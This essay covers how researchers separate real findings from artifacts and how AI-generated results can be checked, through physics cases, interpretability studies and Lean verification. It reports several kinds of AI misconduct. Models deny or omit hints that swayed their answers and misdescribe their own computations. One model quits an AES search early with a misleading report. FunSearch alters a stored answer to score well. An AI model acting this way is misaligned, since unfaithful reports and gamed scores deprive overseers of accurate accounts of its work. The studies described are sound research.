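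The predictions are accurate, so they are not artifacts if the goal is only to predict what race a patient reported. But someone who took them as evidence of a hidden anatomical difference between races could be mistaking a difference in how hospitals image patients for a difference in the patients' bodies. A model meant to diagnose disease could also use this information as a shortcut, and a radiologist would not be able to tell by looking at the X-ray.

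## Finding the mechanism

Researchers still can't fully explain how networks predict race from X-rays. Explaining a result like that requires finding its mechanism, the chain of causes that produces it. Researchers can look for something in nature that would produce a real effect, or for something in the apparatus, sample or analysis that could have imitated one. OPERA's physicists looked in the apparatus and found a loose cable. Disputes over anomalies tend to end when either search succeeds, because a proposed cause usually implies something else that both sides can check.

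### The missing solar neutrinos

The nuclear reactions that power the Sun give off neutrinos. To count the neutrinos, the chemist Raymond Davis filled a tank with about 380,000 litres of dry-cleaning fluid, nearly 1.5 kilometres underground in a South Dakota gold mine. Very occasionally a neutrino turned one of the fluid's chlorine atoms into radioactive argon. Davis flushed out the argon every month or two and counted the atoms as they decayed. In 1968 he reported far fewer argon atoms than the theorist John Bahcall had predicted from a model of the Sun. The shortfall persisted for decades, and Davis's final average was about a third of the prediction.

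To check whether he was missing argon atoms, Davis put a small, known number of them into the tank and recovered them. Later detectors that used water or gallium instead of chlorine also found too few neutrinos.

The solar model was easier to suspect. Davis's detector responded mainly to neutrinos from one rare reaction, whose output rises with roughly the 25th power of the temperature at the Sun's centre. To cut that output to a third, the temperature would only have to be lower by a factor of

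$$\left(\tfrac{1}{3}\right)^{1/25} \approx 0.957$$

or about 4 per cent. Many physicists could believe that astronomers had misjudged the centre of a star by that much. In the 1990s, however, astronomers worked out the speed of sound inside the Sun from vibrations of its surface, and the speeds agreed with the model to within a fraction of a per cent.

Vladimir Gribov and Bruno Pontecorvo had suggested the right explanation in 1969. Neutrinos come in three types, and the Sun makes only electron neutrinos, the only type Davis could detect. If some of them changed type on the way to Earth, he would miss them. In the established theory, neutrinos had no mass, and massless neutrinos can't change type, so the suggestion required new physics.

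It also had a consequence that the other explanations lacked, which was that the missing neutrinos should still be arriving as other types. Physicists looked for them at the Sudbury Neutrino Observatory, a tank of 1,000 tonnes of heavy water in a Canadian nickel mine. Only electron neutrinos can turn the neutron in a deuterium nucleus into a proton, but neutrinos of any type can split the nucleus apart. In June 2001 the team compared its count of electron neutrinos with the count from a Japanese detector that was partly sensitive to the other types, and found a difference of 3.3 sigma. In April 2002 it reported both kinds of reaction from its own tank. In millions of neutrinos per square centimetre per second, the results were

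$$\phi_{\text{electron}} \approx 1.76 \qquad \phi_{\text{all types}} \approx 5.09$$

The solar model predicted 5.05. The Sun was making as many neutrinos as Bahcall had calculated, and about 35 per cent of them were arriving in the form Davis could detect. Later that year KamLAND, another Japanese detector, found that antineutrinos from nuclear reactors also went missing, so the effect did not depend on assumptions about the Sun.

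### Waste heat on the Pioneer spacecraft

NASA launched Pioneer 10 in 1972 and Pioneer 11 in 1973 and tracked them by radio as they left the planets behind. In 1998 John Anderson and colleagues reported that both were slowing down slightly more than gravity could explain. The extra acceleration, directed roughly towards the Sun, was about 8.7 × 10⁻¹⁰ metres per second squared, or a ten-billionth of the gravity at the Earth's surface. Some theorists proposed changes to the law of gravity. Both spacecraft showed the same effect, but this could not rule out a cause on board because they had nearly the same design.

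Heat radiation carries momentum. If a spacecraft of mass m radiates P more watts in one direction than in the opposite one, it accelerates the other way at P/mc, where c is the speed of light. The imbalance needed to explain the anomaly was therefore

$$P = m\,a\,c \approx 241 \times (8.74 \times 10^{-10}) \times (3 \times 10^{8}) \approx 63 \text{ watts}$$

Each Pioneer carried plutonium generators that gave off more than 2,000 watts of heat, so an imbalance of about 3 per cent in the directions the heat escaped would have been enough to cause the acceleration. Jonathan Katz and Edward Murphy separately suggested in 1999 that waste heat was the cause. Anderson's team replied that the imbalance was too small, and that the effect should have faded as the plutonium decayed, whereas the acceleration seemed constant.

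Slava Turyshev, Viktor Toth and colleagues spent years recovering old tracking data, temperature readings and design documents. The longer run of tracking data suggested that the acceleration had been falling. In 2012 they published a computer model of how heat flowed through the spacecraft, and the push it predicted resembled the anomaly in size, direction and rate of decline. They also used the tracking data to make a separate estimate of the push. The two estimates agreed within their errors, which left no anomaly to explain. Groups in Germany and Portugal reached similar conclusions with their own heat models.

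In 1999 waste heat was one possible cause among many. The 2012 model was convincing because the team had used drawings of the spacecraft and temperature readings to calculate the heat's push, rather than adjusting it to fit the anomaly. The acceleration was real, but it was an artifact for people using the spacecraft to test gravity.

### Dust in the BICEP2 signal

In March 2014 physicists announced that BICEP2, a telescope at the South Pole, had detected a faint swirling pattern in the polarisation of the oldest light in the universe. Theorists had predicted that gravitational waves from the universe's first instant would leave such a pattern. The signal's significance was above five sigma. The team had also split its data in many ways, as in the jack-knife tests described earlier, and found no sign of an instrument fault.

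The instrument was working, but dust grains in our galaxy also give off polarised microwaves, which can form the same pattern. Astronomers can tell the two sources apart by comparing their brightness at several frequencies, because the dust is relatively brighter at high frequencies. BICEP2 had observed at only one frequency, 150 gigahertz, so the team had to estimate the dust from models. One model used a map the team had taken from a conference slide.

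The Planck satellite had mapped the whole sky at several frequencies, including 353 gigahertz, where dust dominates. In September 2014 its scientists reported that dust might account for the whole signal. The two teams then pooled their data, and in January 2015 they found no significant evidence of gravitational waves. The BICEP2 team had estimated the waves' strength, relative to the density ripples that seeded galaxies, at 0.20. The joint analysis gave only an upper limit of 0.12.

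Finding the dust removed the evidence for the waves but didn't rule them out. Weaker waves could still have contributed to the pattern, and physicists have kept looking for them. By 2021 BICEP2's successors had lowered the upper limit on the waves' relative strength to 0.036.

### Continental drift before anyone could explain it

A mechanism can settle a dispute, but it is a mistake to reject an effect until somebody supplies one. Geologists are often said to have made this mistake with continental drift. In 1912 the German meteorologist Alfred Wegener proposed that the continents had once been joined. Coastlines on either side of the Atlantic fit together, and the rocks and fossils on them match. Wegener suggested that forces from the Earth's rotation and the tides had pushed the continents apart, but the geophysicist Harold Jeffreys calculated that these forces were far too weak. Wegener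 also overestimated the continents' speed by a factor of about a hundred.

Jeffreys was right about the forces, but his calculation counted against Wegener's explanation rather than against the movement itself. The lack of a known mechanism is good evidence against an effect only if people understand the system well enough that they would probably have thought of one. Geologists in the 1920s knew very little about the Earth's interior. Around 1930 Arthur Holmes proposed that slow currents in the hot rock below might carry the continents along. His idea was roughly right, but it persuaded few geologists because nobody could test it then.

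Better evidence of the movement itself changed their minds. In 1963 Fred Vine and Drummond Matthews proposed an explanation for the magnetic stripes on the ocean floor. If new rock forms at mid-ocean ridges and spreads outwards, it should record each reversal of the Earth's magnetic field, leaving matching stripes on both sides of a ridge. Surveys found the matching stripes, and by the end of the decade most geologists accepted that continents move, although they were still arguing about which forces move them.

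The historian Naomi Oreskes doubts that the lack of a mechanism was the main objection to drift, since geologists had accepted the ice ages without knowing what caused them. She argues that American geologists in particular rejected drift because it conflicted with their ideas of how to do geology. On her account, people may cite a missing mechanism when they have other reasons for disbelief. Either way, the stripes show that researchers can establish an effect by testing its consequences before they know its cause.

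### Signals that fit a theory too well

A convincing mechanism can also lead researchers to accept results they shouldn't. In topological physics, some researchers look for unusual states of electrons that could protect the information in a quantum computer. They usually can't observe these states directly, so they rely on a distinctive signal that theory predicts, which they call a smoking gun. For example, a state called a Majorana mode should produce a peak in a device's electrical conductance at zero voltage.

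Sergey Frolov of the University of Pittsburgh and colleagues argued in *Science* in 2026 that such signals are not distinctive enough. They made tiny devices that were not in a topological state and obtained patterns that matched the accepted signals for several of the field's milestones. Ordinary effects, such as electrons trapped in a small space, produced these patterns. The team obtained them by carefully tuning the devices while taking data and then selecting the best examples from many similar patterns that did not match. Frolov and Vincent Mourik had earlier questioned a prominent 2018 report of a Majorana signal after examining more of its data, and *Nature* retracted the paper in 2021.

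This shows that a theory gains little support from a signal that other causes can also produce, especially when researchers know what the signal should look like and keep adjusting the device until they see it. Some of the reported topological states may still be real. Frolov and colleagues recommend sharing and analysing much larger datasets, so that readers can see how often the pattern appears and whether it changes with the settings as the theory requires.

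### Looking inside a model

People can look for the cause of an AI system's surprising conclusion in the world or in the model. Interpretability researchers look in the model, by studying its computations. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku answered short prompts. They built a simpler stand-in for the model out of parts that respond to recognisable concepts, then mapped which parts influenced which. When the prompt asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, parts that represent Texas became active and helped to produce the answer, Austin. The team then intervened, as researchers at Parkes did by opening the oven door. They replaced the activity for Texas with the activity for California, and the model answered Sacramento.

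Such work can show that a model relied on something irrelevant, which would be a strong reason to discount its conclusion. It is less useful for confirming a conclusion, because a model that reasons sensibly from faulty data will still be wrong, and its computation may look fine. The methods are also incomplete. Lindsey and colleagues got a satisfying account for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the stand-in may not always work the way the original does.

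Asking the model how it reached its answer would be much easier, but its explanation may be inaccurate. When Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, they found that one computation estimated the size of the sum while another, running in parallel, worked out its last digit. When asked for its method, the model described the standard school method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. In another test, a user gave the model a hard calculation and a suggested answer. The written working looked like an ordinary derivation, but internally the model used the suggested answer to choose intermediate steps that would lead to it.

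In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic measured how often written reasoning omits such influences. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured a certain option. If a model switched to the hinted answer, they checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned it 25 per cent of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1's 39 per cent. William Walden extended the experiment in *Reasoning Models Will Blatantly Lie About Their Reasoning* (2026) by asking models directly about the hints. The models often denied using hints that had demonstrably changed their answers.

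Written reasoning is more informative when a model needs it to reach the answer. In 2025 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, repeated the hint test with hints too complicated to use without working them out in writing. The reasoning then almost always showed that the model had used them. So a long derivation that the model could not have done without writing it out is better evidence of how it reached its answer than a short justification for an answer it could have guessed.

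Readers can also check whether an explanation is true, regardless of where it came from. A valid argument remains valid even if the model reached its answer another way, and an explanation that refers to data can be checked against the data.

### Right answers with wrong explanations

Eulig (2026), in *Correct Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, made such comparisons with AI agents that write and run code. Eulig, a physicist at Harvard, gave the agents a simulation of a light detector in ice and asked whether the arrival times of the light could show which of two particles had passed, a muon or an electron. A muon travels in a straight line and gives off light at a fixed angle, so some of its light reaches the detector in a sharp burst. An electron sets off a compact shower of particles, whose light arrives spread over about ten nanoseconds. A good way to tell them apart is to measure the share of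 the photons that arrive within a short time W of the first one:

$$f_{\text{early}}(W) = \frac{\text{photons arriving within } W \text{ of the first}}{\text{all photons detected}}$$

With W at one nanosecond and the particle passing ten metres away, the average share was 0.37 for muons and 0.17 for electrons.

None of the five agents that received only the question settled on this measure. Three of them calculated a similar-looking one, the share of photons arriving in the first 20 to 25 per cent of each event's total duration. At ten metres it separated the particles well, with averages of 0.92 for electrons and 0.69 for muons. The agents said this was because electrons produce a sharper initial burst, but the opposite is true. Electron events contained about eight times as many photons, so they were more likely to include a few very late ones. Those late photons stretched the event's duration,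 so nearly all the others fell in its first quarter. At 25 metres both particles produced only about four photons per event, and the difference disappeared.

Someone who tested only whether this measure worked at ten metres would have approved it and might then have relied on it at distances where it fails. Eulig calls this "correct answer, wrong mechanism". The table shows how often it occurred in 28 runs with four sets of instructions.

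| What the agent received | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Only the question | 3 of 5 | 0 of 2 |
| A five-step procedure that included challenging its own conclusions | 0 of 5 | 2 of 2 |
| The right measure and the physics behind it | 0 of 5 | 0 of 2 |
| Background information that was partly false | 1 of 5 | 1 of 2 |

The procedure seemed to help Claude but not the Gemini models. Most Claude agents that followed it still tried only windows of five nanoseconds or more, which blurred the burst, and then gave up on early light. When Eulig supplied the right measure, all five Claude agents used it correctly and noticed that it became unreliable at 25 metres.

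All five Claude agents that received the partly false background rejected the false part after looking at the data. One of them then made a similar mistake. It chose to measure the overall spread of arrival times and claimed that a muon's light naturally spreads over 10 to 15 nanoseconds, although its own results gave 6.73 nanoseconds at ten metres. An agent that corrects a user's error may still need someone to check its own explanation.

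As a simple check, Eulig proposes working out what the agent's explanation predicts under conditions the agent did not use to support it, then running the simulation under those conditions. The Sudbury physicists did the same when they looked for the neutrinos that should have changed type. The check exposed four of the seven wrong explanations. To expose the other three, Eulig had to compare the agents' measure with the right one, which nobody would have for a real discovery. Neither check can prove an explanation correct, since a wrong one may pass every test anyone tries.

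The study is too small to show how common the problem is. It used one simulation, and Eulig alone classified the runs and devised the checks afterwards, so the checks' perfect record on these seven cases is weak evidence of how they would perform on new ones. Eulig also judged the agents by their final reports and did not examine the computation inside the models.

A model can also predict well without having learned a general law. Zhang Jiaxin (2026), in *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破*, describes an experiment in which Sendhil Mullainathan of MIT and colleagues gave a model several simulated planetary systems that all obeyed Newton's law of gravity. The model learned something about the orbits, but when the researchers looked for the law behind its answers, they found a different wrong law for each system. Anyone using such a model on a new solar system would have no reason to trust it.

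### An unexplained pattern in viral DNA

On 23 September 2026 Anthropic announced that its Claude agents had found an unusual pattern in the DNA of viruses that infect bacteria. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) compared the pattern to CRISPR, a pattern of repeats in bacterial DNA that became the basis of a gene-editing technology. About 950 agents had spent 21 hours searching a database for interesting reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. According to Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026), the agents gathered more than 200,000 of these enzymes, picked out 3,500 candidate systems and wrote reports on 20.

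One of the 20 consisted of a known enzyme, a partner gene beside it and a long row of repeats, each about 200 DNA letters long. Anthropic named it ART, for array-associated reverse transcriptases. The repeats are visible in the sequence itself, so they are not an artifact of the analysis. Anthropic's scientists also found in the laboratory that the virus copies the row into separate short RNA molecules when it infects a bacterium. But nobody knows what the system does for the virus. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic's Wet Lab and the Disputed Claude Enzyme Claim* (2026) quotes the company's technical report, in which the researchers write that they "have not shown that the RT [the enzyme] is active".

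In *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues say that an agent noticed the repeats by reading the DNA directly. They attribute this to signals inside the Mythos 5 model that respond to repeated DNA. If they are right, this explains how the model found the pattern and may help people judge which other patterns it would notice or miss, but it doesn't help explain what the repeats are for.

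Several biologists objected to the word "discovery". Lucas Harrington argued in a widely shared post that finding an odd cluster of genes and repeats is often the easy part, and the real discovery is working out what it does. According to *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026), *MIT Technology Review* took a similar view but said that narrowing 200,000 candidates to a few was legitimate scientific work. But Feng Zhang, a pioneer of CRISPR gene editing at MIT, called the finding "genuinely intriguing".

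Zhang's own laboratory has met Harrington's standard. According to the McGovern Institute at MIT, the team searched for relatives of the part of a CRISPR protein that holds its RNA guide and found TIGR-Tas, another system with rows of repeats, sometimes found in viruses that infect bacteria. The team then showed that the repeats supply guides that direct a protein to matching DNA. Anthropic has no such result for ART. Harrington's standard may be too strict as a definition, though. Biologists noticed CRISPR's repeats in 1987 and did not show until 2007 that they help bacteria fight viruses, but the first observation was worth reporting even without an explanation.

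A second dispute was over who found the pattern first. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said his team had studied the same enzymes since 2022 and had known about the repeats for more than a year. They called the systems "jumbotrons", after the unusually large viruses that carry them, but had not published their findings. They had also used Claude to write code and draft manuscripts, and Mestre worried that Anthropic had trained later models on this material. Seth Shipman, a bioengineer at the Gladstone Institutes, said that many people in the field knew about such systems.

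Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier published work describing ART, that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations, and that its biologists had no access to them. The first point is consistent with Mestre's account, because the Copenhagen research was unpublished. Mestre later told CNN that the two findings were essentially the same, but that he was not accusing Anthropic of deliberately taking his work and could not show that it had. He thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than the announcement implied.

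The company's accounts of that guidance differ somewhat. According to the announcement, its scientists' involvement "was limited to the initial prompt and the lab work", while its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that Claude had found the system mostly but not entirely by itself. The technical report describes an initial search without human intervention, after which the scientists directed the analysis and Claude wrote and ran the code.

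Philosophers also disagree about whether an AI system can make a discovery. Some hold that a discoverer needs abilities such as awareness of its own reasoning, which they think AI systems lack. Duede and Friedman reject that requirement in *Epistemic Gaps and the Attribution of (AI) Discovery*. Their argument is about who deserves credit, so it would not change how much anyone knows about ART.

If Mestre is right about the dates, Anthropic's claim to be first is weaker, but the pattern is just as real. Where Claude's knowledge came from matters more for judging its next finding. If the agent picked the repeats out of raw data, it might find other systems nobody has noticed, but it showed much less ability if it had absorbed a biologist's drafts. The published evidence can't fully settle which happened, although Anthropic's denial and the record of the agent reading the sequence both favour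 the raw data explanation.

Anthropic posted a fuller version of its paper on 11 October 2026. Five days later Recul reported that ART's function was still unknown and that outsiders could not compare the two teams' work, because Mestre's was still unpublished. Dated copies of the Copenhagen drafts could show who saw the repeats first. Biologists could learn what the repeats do by disabling the enzyme, the partner gene and the repeats one at a time and seeing what changes when the virus infects a bacterium.

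## Conclusions that can be checked directly: proofs, counterexamples and working code

Biologists need laboratory work to find out what ART does, but some conclusions are much easier to check. In 1769 the mathematician Leonhard Euler conjectured that four fifth powers of positive whole numbers could never add up to another fifth power. In 1966 Leon Lander and Thomas Parkin used a computer to look for an exception and found

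$$27^5 + 84^5 + 110^5 + 133^5 = 144^5$$

A computer had to search a huge number of combinations to find that 27⁵ + 84⁵ + 110⁵ + 133⁵ = 144⁵, a counterexample to Euler's sum of powers conjecture. Anyone with a calculator can confirm that both sides equal 61,917,364,224, without trusting the computer or its programmers.

When a conclusion is hard to find but easy to check, it hardly matters whether an opaque system found it. In July 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Claude Fable 5 had settled the Jacobian conjecture, an old problem about which polynomial formulas can be reversed. The answer was a simple counterexample, like Lander and Parkin's, that people can check by calculation.

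Checking an example only helps with claims that something exists. If the 1966 search had found nothing, the first exception might still have been just beyond the numbers it covered. When an AI system reports that a problem has no solution, people have nothing to test unless the system also supplies a proof.

### The attacks on HAWK and AES

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes two attacks that the company's Claude Mythos Preview model found on cryptographic methods. Each cost about $100,000 in computing, and neither threatens any system in use. One was much harder to check than the other.

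HAWK is a proposed method for digital signatures, which prove who sent a message. It was designed to resist quantum computers and had survived two years of expert review in a competition run by NIST, the US standards agency. Its security depends on a lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions. Earlier research had shown that a certain kind of symmetry in the lattice would help an attacker, but nobody knew whether an attacker could find one until Claude did. For HAWK-256, a small version that the designers had provided as a challenge, this cut the expected work of recovering a secret key from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. Recovering full-sized keys is still impractical, but they would have to be twice as long to be as strong as the designers intended, which would remove much of HAWK's appeal.

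Several Claude agents worked on the problem together, and two of them investigated the idea that led to the attack. One wrongly rejected it as infeasible, but the other found a way to use it, and they exchanged messages until both agreed that it worked. If the second agent had not looked at the idea, the researchers would have received a report that it failed, with nothing they could run to check the report.

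Finding, developing and verifying the attack took about 60 hours. The researcher in charge was not an expert on lattices, but this mattered little because the attack comes with code. A sceptic can generate a secret key, give the program only the public information and see whether it recovers the key. A faulty method would almost never pass. For a 128-bit key, for example, the chance of a lucky guess is

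$$2^{-128} \approx 3 \times 10^{-39}$$

The sceptic has to keep the secret key where the program can't read it, because FunSearch once got a good score by altering a stored answer. The demonstration covers only the weakened version, so for full-sized keys people rely on a mathematical analysis of how the work grows with key size.

The second attack was on AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. AES-128 scrambles data in ten rounds, and cryptographers study versions with fewer rounds to learn how much margin the full cipher has. The best attacks on seven rounds store intermediate results in a large table, and at one stage the attacker had to try 256 possible values and look up each one. Claude invented a fingerprint that is the same whichever of the 256 values is correct, so the attacker no longer has to guess. The fingerprint takes longer to compute, but with some other savings the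 attack became 200 to 800 times faster, depending on the measure.

Nobody can test this attack by running it, because it requires the encrypted versions of 2¹⁰⁵ chosen messages and 2⁸⁹ cipher operations, which would take about 20 billion years at a billion per second. People therefore had to check the argument itself. Claude developed the idea in about a week, but two researchers needed nearly a month to become confident that it was correct. They were not cryptographers and had to learn the subject as they went. Experts would have needed less time, but they would still have had to read the argument.

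Another of Claude's attacks, on 13 of the 24 rounds of a cipher called LEA, runs in under an hour on a desktop computer. Anthropic had spent less time studying this attack than the AES one but was much more confident in it, because researchers could pick a random key and watch the program recover it.

Claude had at first declined to work seriously on AES. In early runs it reported that it had found nothing "because there's nothing easy to find". After a researcher told it to look for new ideas and sent a few more encouraging messages, it found the improvement within days. Its early reports were poor evidence about AES because it had barely searched.

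### Whether checking is now the bottleneck

Citing the two attacks, Johns Hopkins cryptographer Matthew Green argues on the blog Cryptography Engineering that verification is now the bottleneck in research with AI, because models are good at producing real results but even better at producing misleading results that look real. He makes exceptions for attacks that run, simple counterexamples and machine-checked proofs of well-understood theorems. Experts have to spend a long time reading everything else. He even doubts how real the AES speed-up is, since it exists only on paper and might shrink if somebody worked out every detail.

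Anthropic similarly predicts that human researchers may become the bottleneck in judging whether AI results are correct, new and useful. Its own experience supports this, since its researchers spent most of their time over several months checking Claude's cryptography.

However, AI has also made mathematical proofs much easier to check. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) reports that a formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took people about 20 work-years and ran to about 500,000 lines. It also reports that in 2026 Anthropic's AI produced a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. Green's argument is therefore weaker for theorems that people can state precisely in a formal language. It remains strong for claims such as the AES speed-up, where Green points out that experts would also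 have to check that the formal statement is the right one.

### How a machine checks a proof

An ordinary mathematical proof leaves out steps that readers can fill in. A formal proof includes all of them, so a computer can check it against the basic rules of logic. Most mathematicians who write formal proofs use Lean, a programming language and proof checker that Leonardo de Moura introduced in 2013. They also rely on Mathlib, a shared library of nearly 300,000 theorems and more than 100,000 definitions. The process has five main steps:

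1. Somebody writes the theorem in Lean, using definitions from Mathlib or adding new ones.
2. A person or an AI system writes a proof, by any method at all.
3. Lean converts the proof into elementary steps, and a small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from the axioms, the definitions and what came before.
4. The user asks Lean to list the axioms behind the theorem. Writers can skip a step by typing the word "sorry", and any such gap appears on the list as an extra axiom. A complete proof normally needs only three standard axioms.
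5. For proofs from an untrusted source, another program confirms that the theorem matches a trusted copy of the statement, and independently written checkers go through the proof again.

If every step of the proof passes the check, the formal statement follows from the axioms. This holds even when the proof comes from a language model that would also write supposed proofs of false statements, like those in the BrokenMath tests.

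The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* groups unreviewed AI-generated proofs with proofs by someone trying to cheat, and recommends the full checking procedure for them. Users who follow it still assume that Lean's logic is consistent, that no fault affects all the checkers, that the comparison program works and that the trusted statement is correct.

Faults in proof checkers are rare but possible. In *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, de Moura (2026) reports that in July 2026 a false, AI-assisted disproof of a famous conjecture passed two checkers. Each had a different bug, which its developers have since fixed. Independent checkers protect well against accidental errors but less well against somebody looking for an invalid proof that both will accept.

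Developers responded by writing more checkers, bringing the total to 36, and by proving mathematically that some of them work. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes one of these verified checkers. Breitner, who works on Lean, had not seen any AI agent try to exploit a Lean bug unless someone had asked it to.

### Whether the formal statement is the right one

Lean can confirm that a statement has a proof but not that the statement means what people think it does. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) illustrates this with Fermat's Last Theorem, which concerns positive whole numbers a, b and c. A beginner might write that for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, with n at least 3,

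$$a^n + b^n \neq c^n$$

This looks right but is false, because Lean counts zero as a natural number and both sides are equal when a, b and c are all zero. Nobody could prove it, so the mistake would come to light. A mistake that makes a statement trivially true is more dangerous, because Lean will accept a proof of it. This happens if somebody accidentally adds a condition that no numbers can meet. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* warns that people can easily write a complicated statement, name it after the Riemann hypothesis and prove it without having proved the Riemann hypothesis.

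A statement is harder to check when it needs more new definitions. An expert can read the Fermat example in seconds. In November 2026 a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, an open problem in geometry, needed more than 10,000 lines of definitions not yet in Mathlib. The company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem about the building blocks of symmetry, whose statement depends on about 5,600 lines of AI-written definitions. Xena reported meeting nobody who claimed to have checked them carefully. The best evidence that the definitions are right is that Axiom's system could prove the theorem, since most mistakes in them would probably have made the formal statement false. But a mistake could also have made the statement easier to prove.

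A formal proof may also cover less than the paper it accompanies. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, and 290 of the theorems came with Lean code. For about 38 of these, the code did not state the paper's main theorem. One paper contains a claimed proof of Lech's conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise, but a reader who assumed that Lean had checked the main result whenever a paper came with Lean code would have been wrong about one time in eight.

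### The Navier–Stokes proof

On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced that about 10,000 AI agents had solved a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. The agents proved that a smoothly varying fluid, starting at rest, can reach infinite speed in a finite time if a smooth outside force acts on it. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra model then took 17 hours to write the proof in Lean and check it. Quanta Magazine reports that this gave mathematicians confidence in the result.

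People still had to decide what the theorem means. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for a proof of any one of four statements. OpenAI proved two of them, both of which allow an outside force, but said that it did not intend to claim the prize. The Next Web interprets this as a sign that the company was unsure whether its result met the criteria. Lean can't settle that question, because the answer depends on which problem the institute meant to set. The physical meaning also needs interpretation. The equations treat fluids as continuous, but real fluids consist of molecules, so the proof identifies conditions under which the equations stop describing real fluids, rather than showing that water can reach infinite speed.

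The Lean check also doesn't establish that the written proof is correct. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, explain why with a simple example. They asked GPT-6 Astra to translate into Lean a proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. Their proof was deliberately wrong, because it claimed that

$$x^3 - x^2 - x + 1 = (x - 1)(x + 1)^2$$

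The model replaced the mistake with the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and Lean accepted the result. The theorem was true and the Lean proof was valid, but the user's proof was still wrong. A system that keeps revising its translation until Lean accepts it will tend to repair errors this way.

Bastounis and colleagues found two places where OpenAI's written proof and its Lean proof differ. In one, the paper bounds the first m derivatives of a certain solution using the first m + 4 derivatives of the function it comes from:

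$$\|N^{-1}F\|_{C^m} \le C_m\,\|F\|_{C^{m+4}}$$

In one case, the Lean proof has m + 5 in place of m + 4, so it assumes more and proves a weaker bound. In the other, the Lean proof reaches a different bound by a different argument. Neither difference casts doubt on the theorem, and Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that the written proof is wrong. But a mathematician who used the paper's stronger bound elsewhere would be relying on a step that Lean had not checked.

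They also argue that no computer program could translate every mathematical text faithfully, because resolving some ambiguities is harder than any problem a computer can solve. This result concerns the hardest possible cases. Experts can still compare a particular paper with its Lean code, as Bastounis and colleagues did, although they found the work slow and delicate.

Mathematicians have learned little from the proof so far, according to NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026). They believe the 166-page manuscript is technically correct but find it very hard to read. James Maynard of the University of Oxford said it had been difficult to extract "any human understanding" from it. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University, who uses AI in research, said it was "not written for humans". Mathematicians usually want to know why a theorem is true,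 partly so that they can use the same ideas on other problems, and the Lean check can't provide that explanation.

### The Riemann proof

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge released on 20 November 2026 took this further, because it came without a paper. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) reports that Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, found the proof with Claude and published only a four-page note and the Lean code. The code runs to 17 million lines, far more than anyone could read.

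People could nevertheless check it within a day, largely because the statement was already in Mathlib, where experts in Lean and number theory had examined it. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains that volunteers wrote the statement in a separate file that used only Mathlib, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched this statement exactly. Several checkers accepted the proof, including two that have themselves been mathematically proved reliable. The volunteers ran these checks on an exported copy of the proof, so harmful code hidden in the original files could not run.

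Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, repeated the checks on the university's computers. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) reports that all 175,187 files compiled and that the theorems depended only on Lean's three standard axioms. A second checker found no errors in nearly 1.5 million definitions and intermediate results.

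Explaining the proof has been slower. Rubinstein began writing an account for human readers with help from several AI systems, and by 22 November the draft was 265 pages long. It derives the Riemann hypothesis from one main inequality and reduces that inequality to thirteen further claims, none of which it proves outright. Mathematicians could therefore be certain that the Riemann hypothesis was true before any of them could explain the whole argument.

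Some mathematicians doubt that a formal check is enough to know a claim is true. Benjamin Friedman, a researcher at the Université du Québec à Montréal, argues in *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) that believing a claim because Lean has verified it is basically an appeal to authority. Friedman believes such claims, but would not call them known without having studied them personally. By that standard, mathematicians know few of the theorems they use, since they routinely accept results from other fields because referees approved them. Someone who reruns the Riemann checks takes less on trust, relying only on the checkers, the computer and the experts who vetted the statement. Friedman is right, though, that rerunning the checks is not the same as understanding the argument.

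### The lattice results of November 2026

Even when a theorem is certain, experts may still have to work out whether it matters. On 16 November 2026 Anthropic privately shared drafts of four papers on lattice cryptography with independent cryptographers and the US government. Its unreleased Claude models had produced the results, with proofs checked in Lean. One paper describes a way for a quantum computer to attack lattices with a special algebraic structure. Two of NIST's new standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, are based on lattices of this kind, and most web browsers already use ML-KEM.

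Rumours of a major break in encryption spread before Anthropic published its papers on 30 November. Otto (2026), in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention*, reports that 21 cryptographers from universities and industry formed a panel, the Cryptography Incident Review Group, to assess such findings. The panel published its assessment on the same day as the papers.

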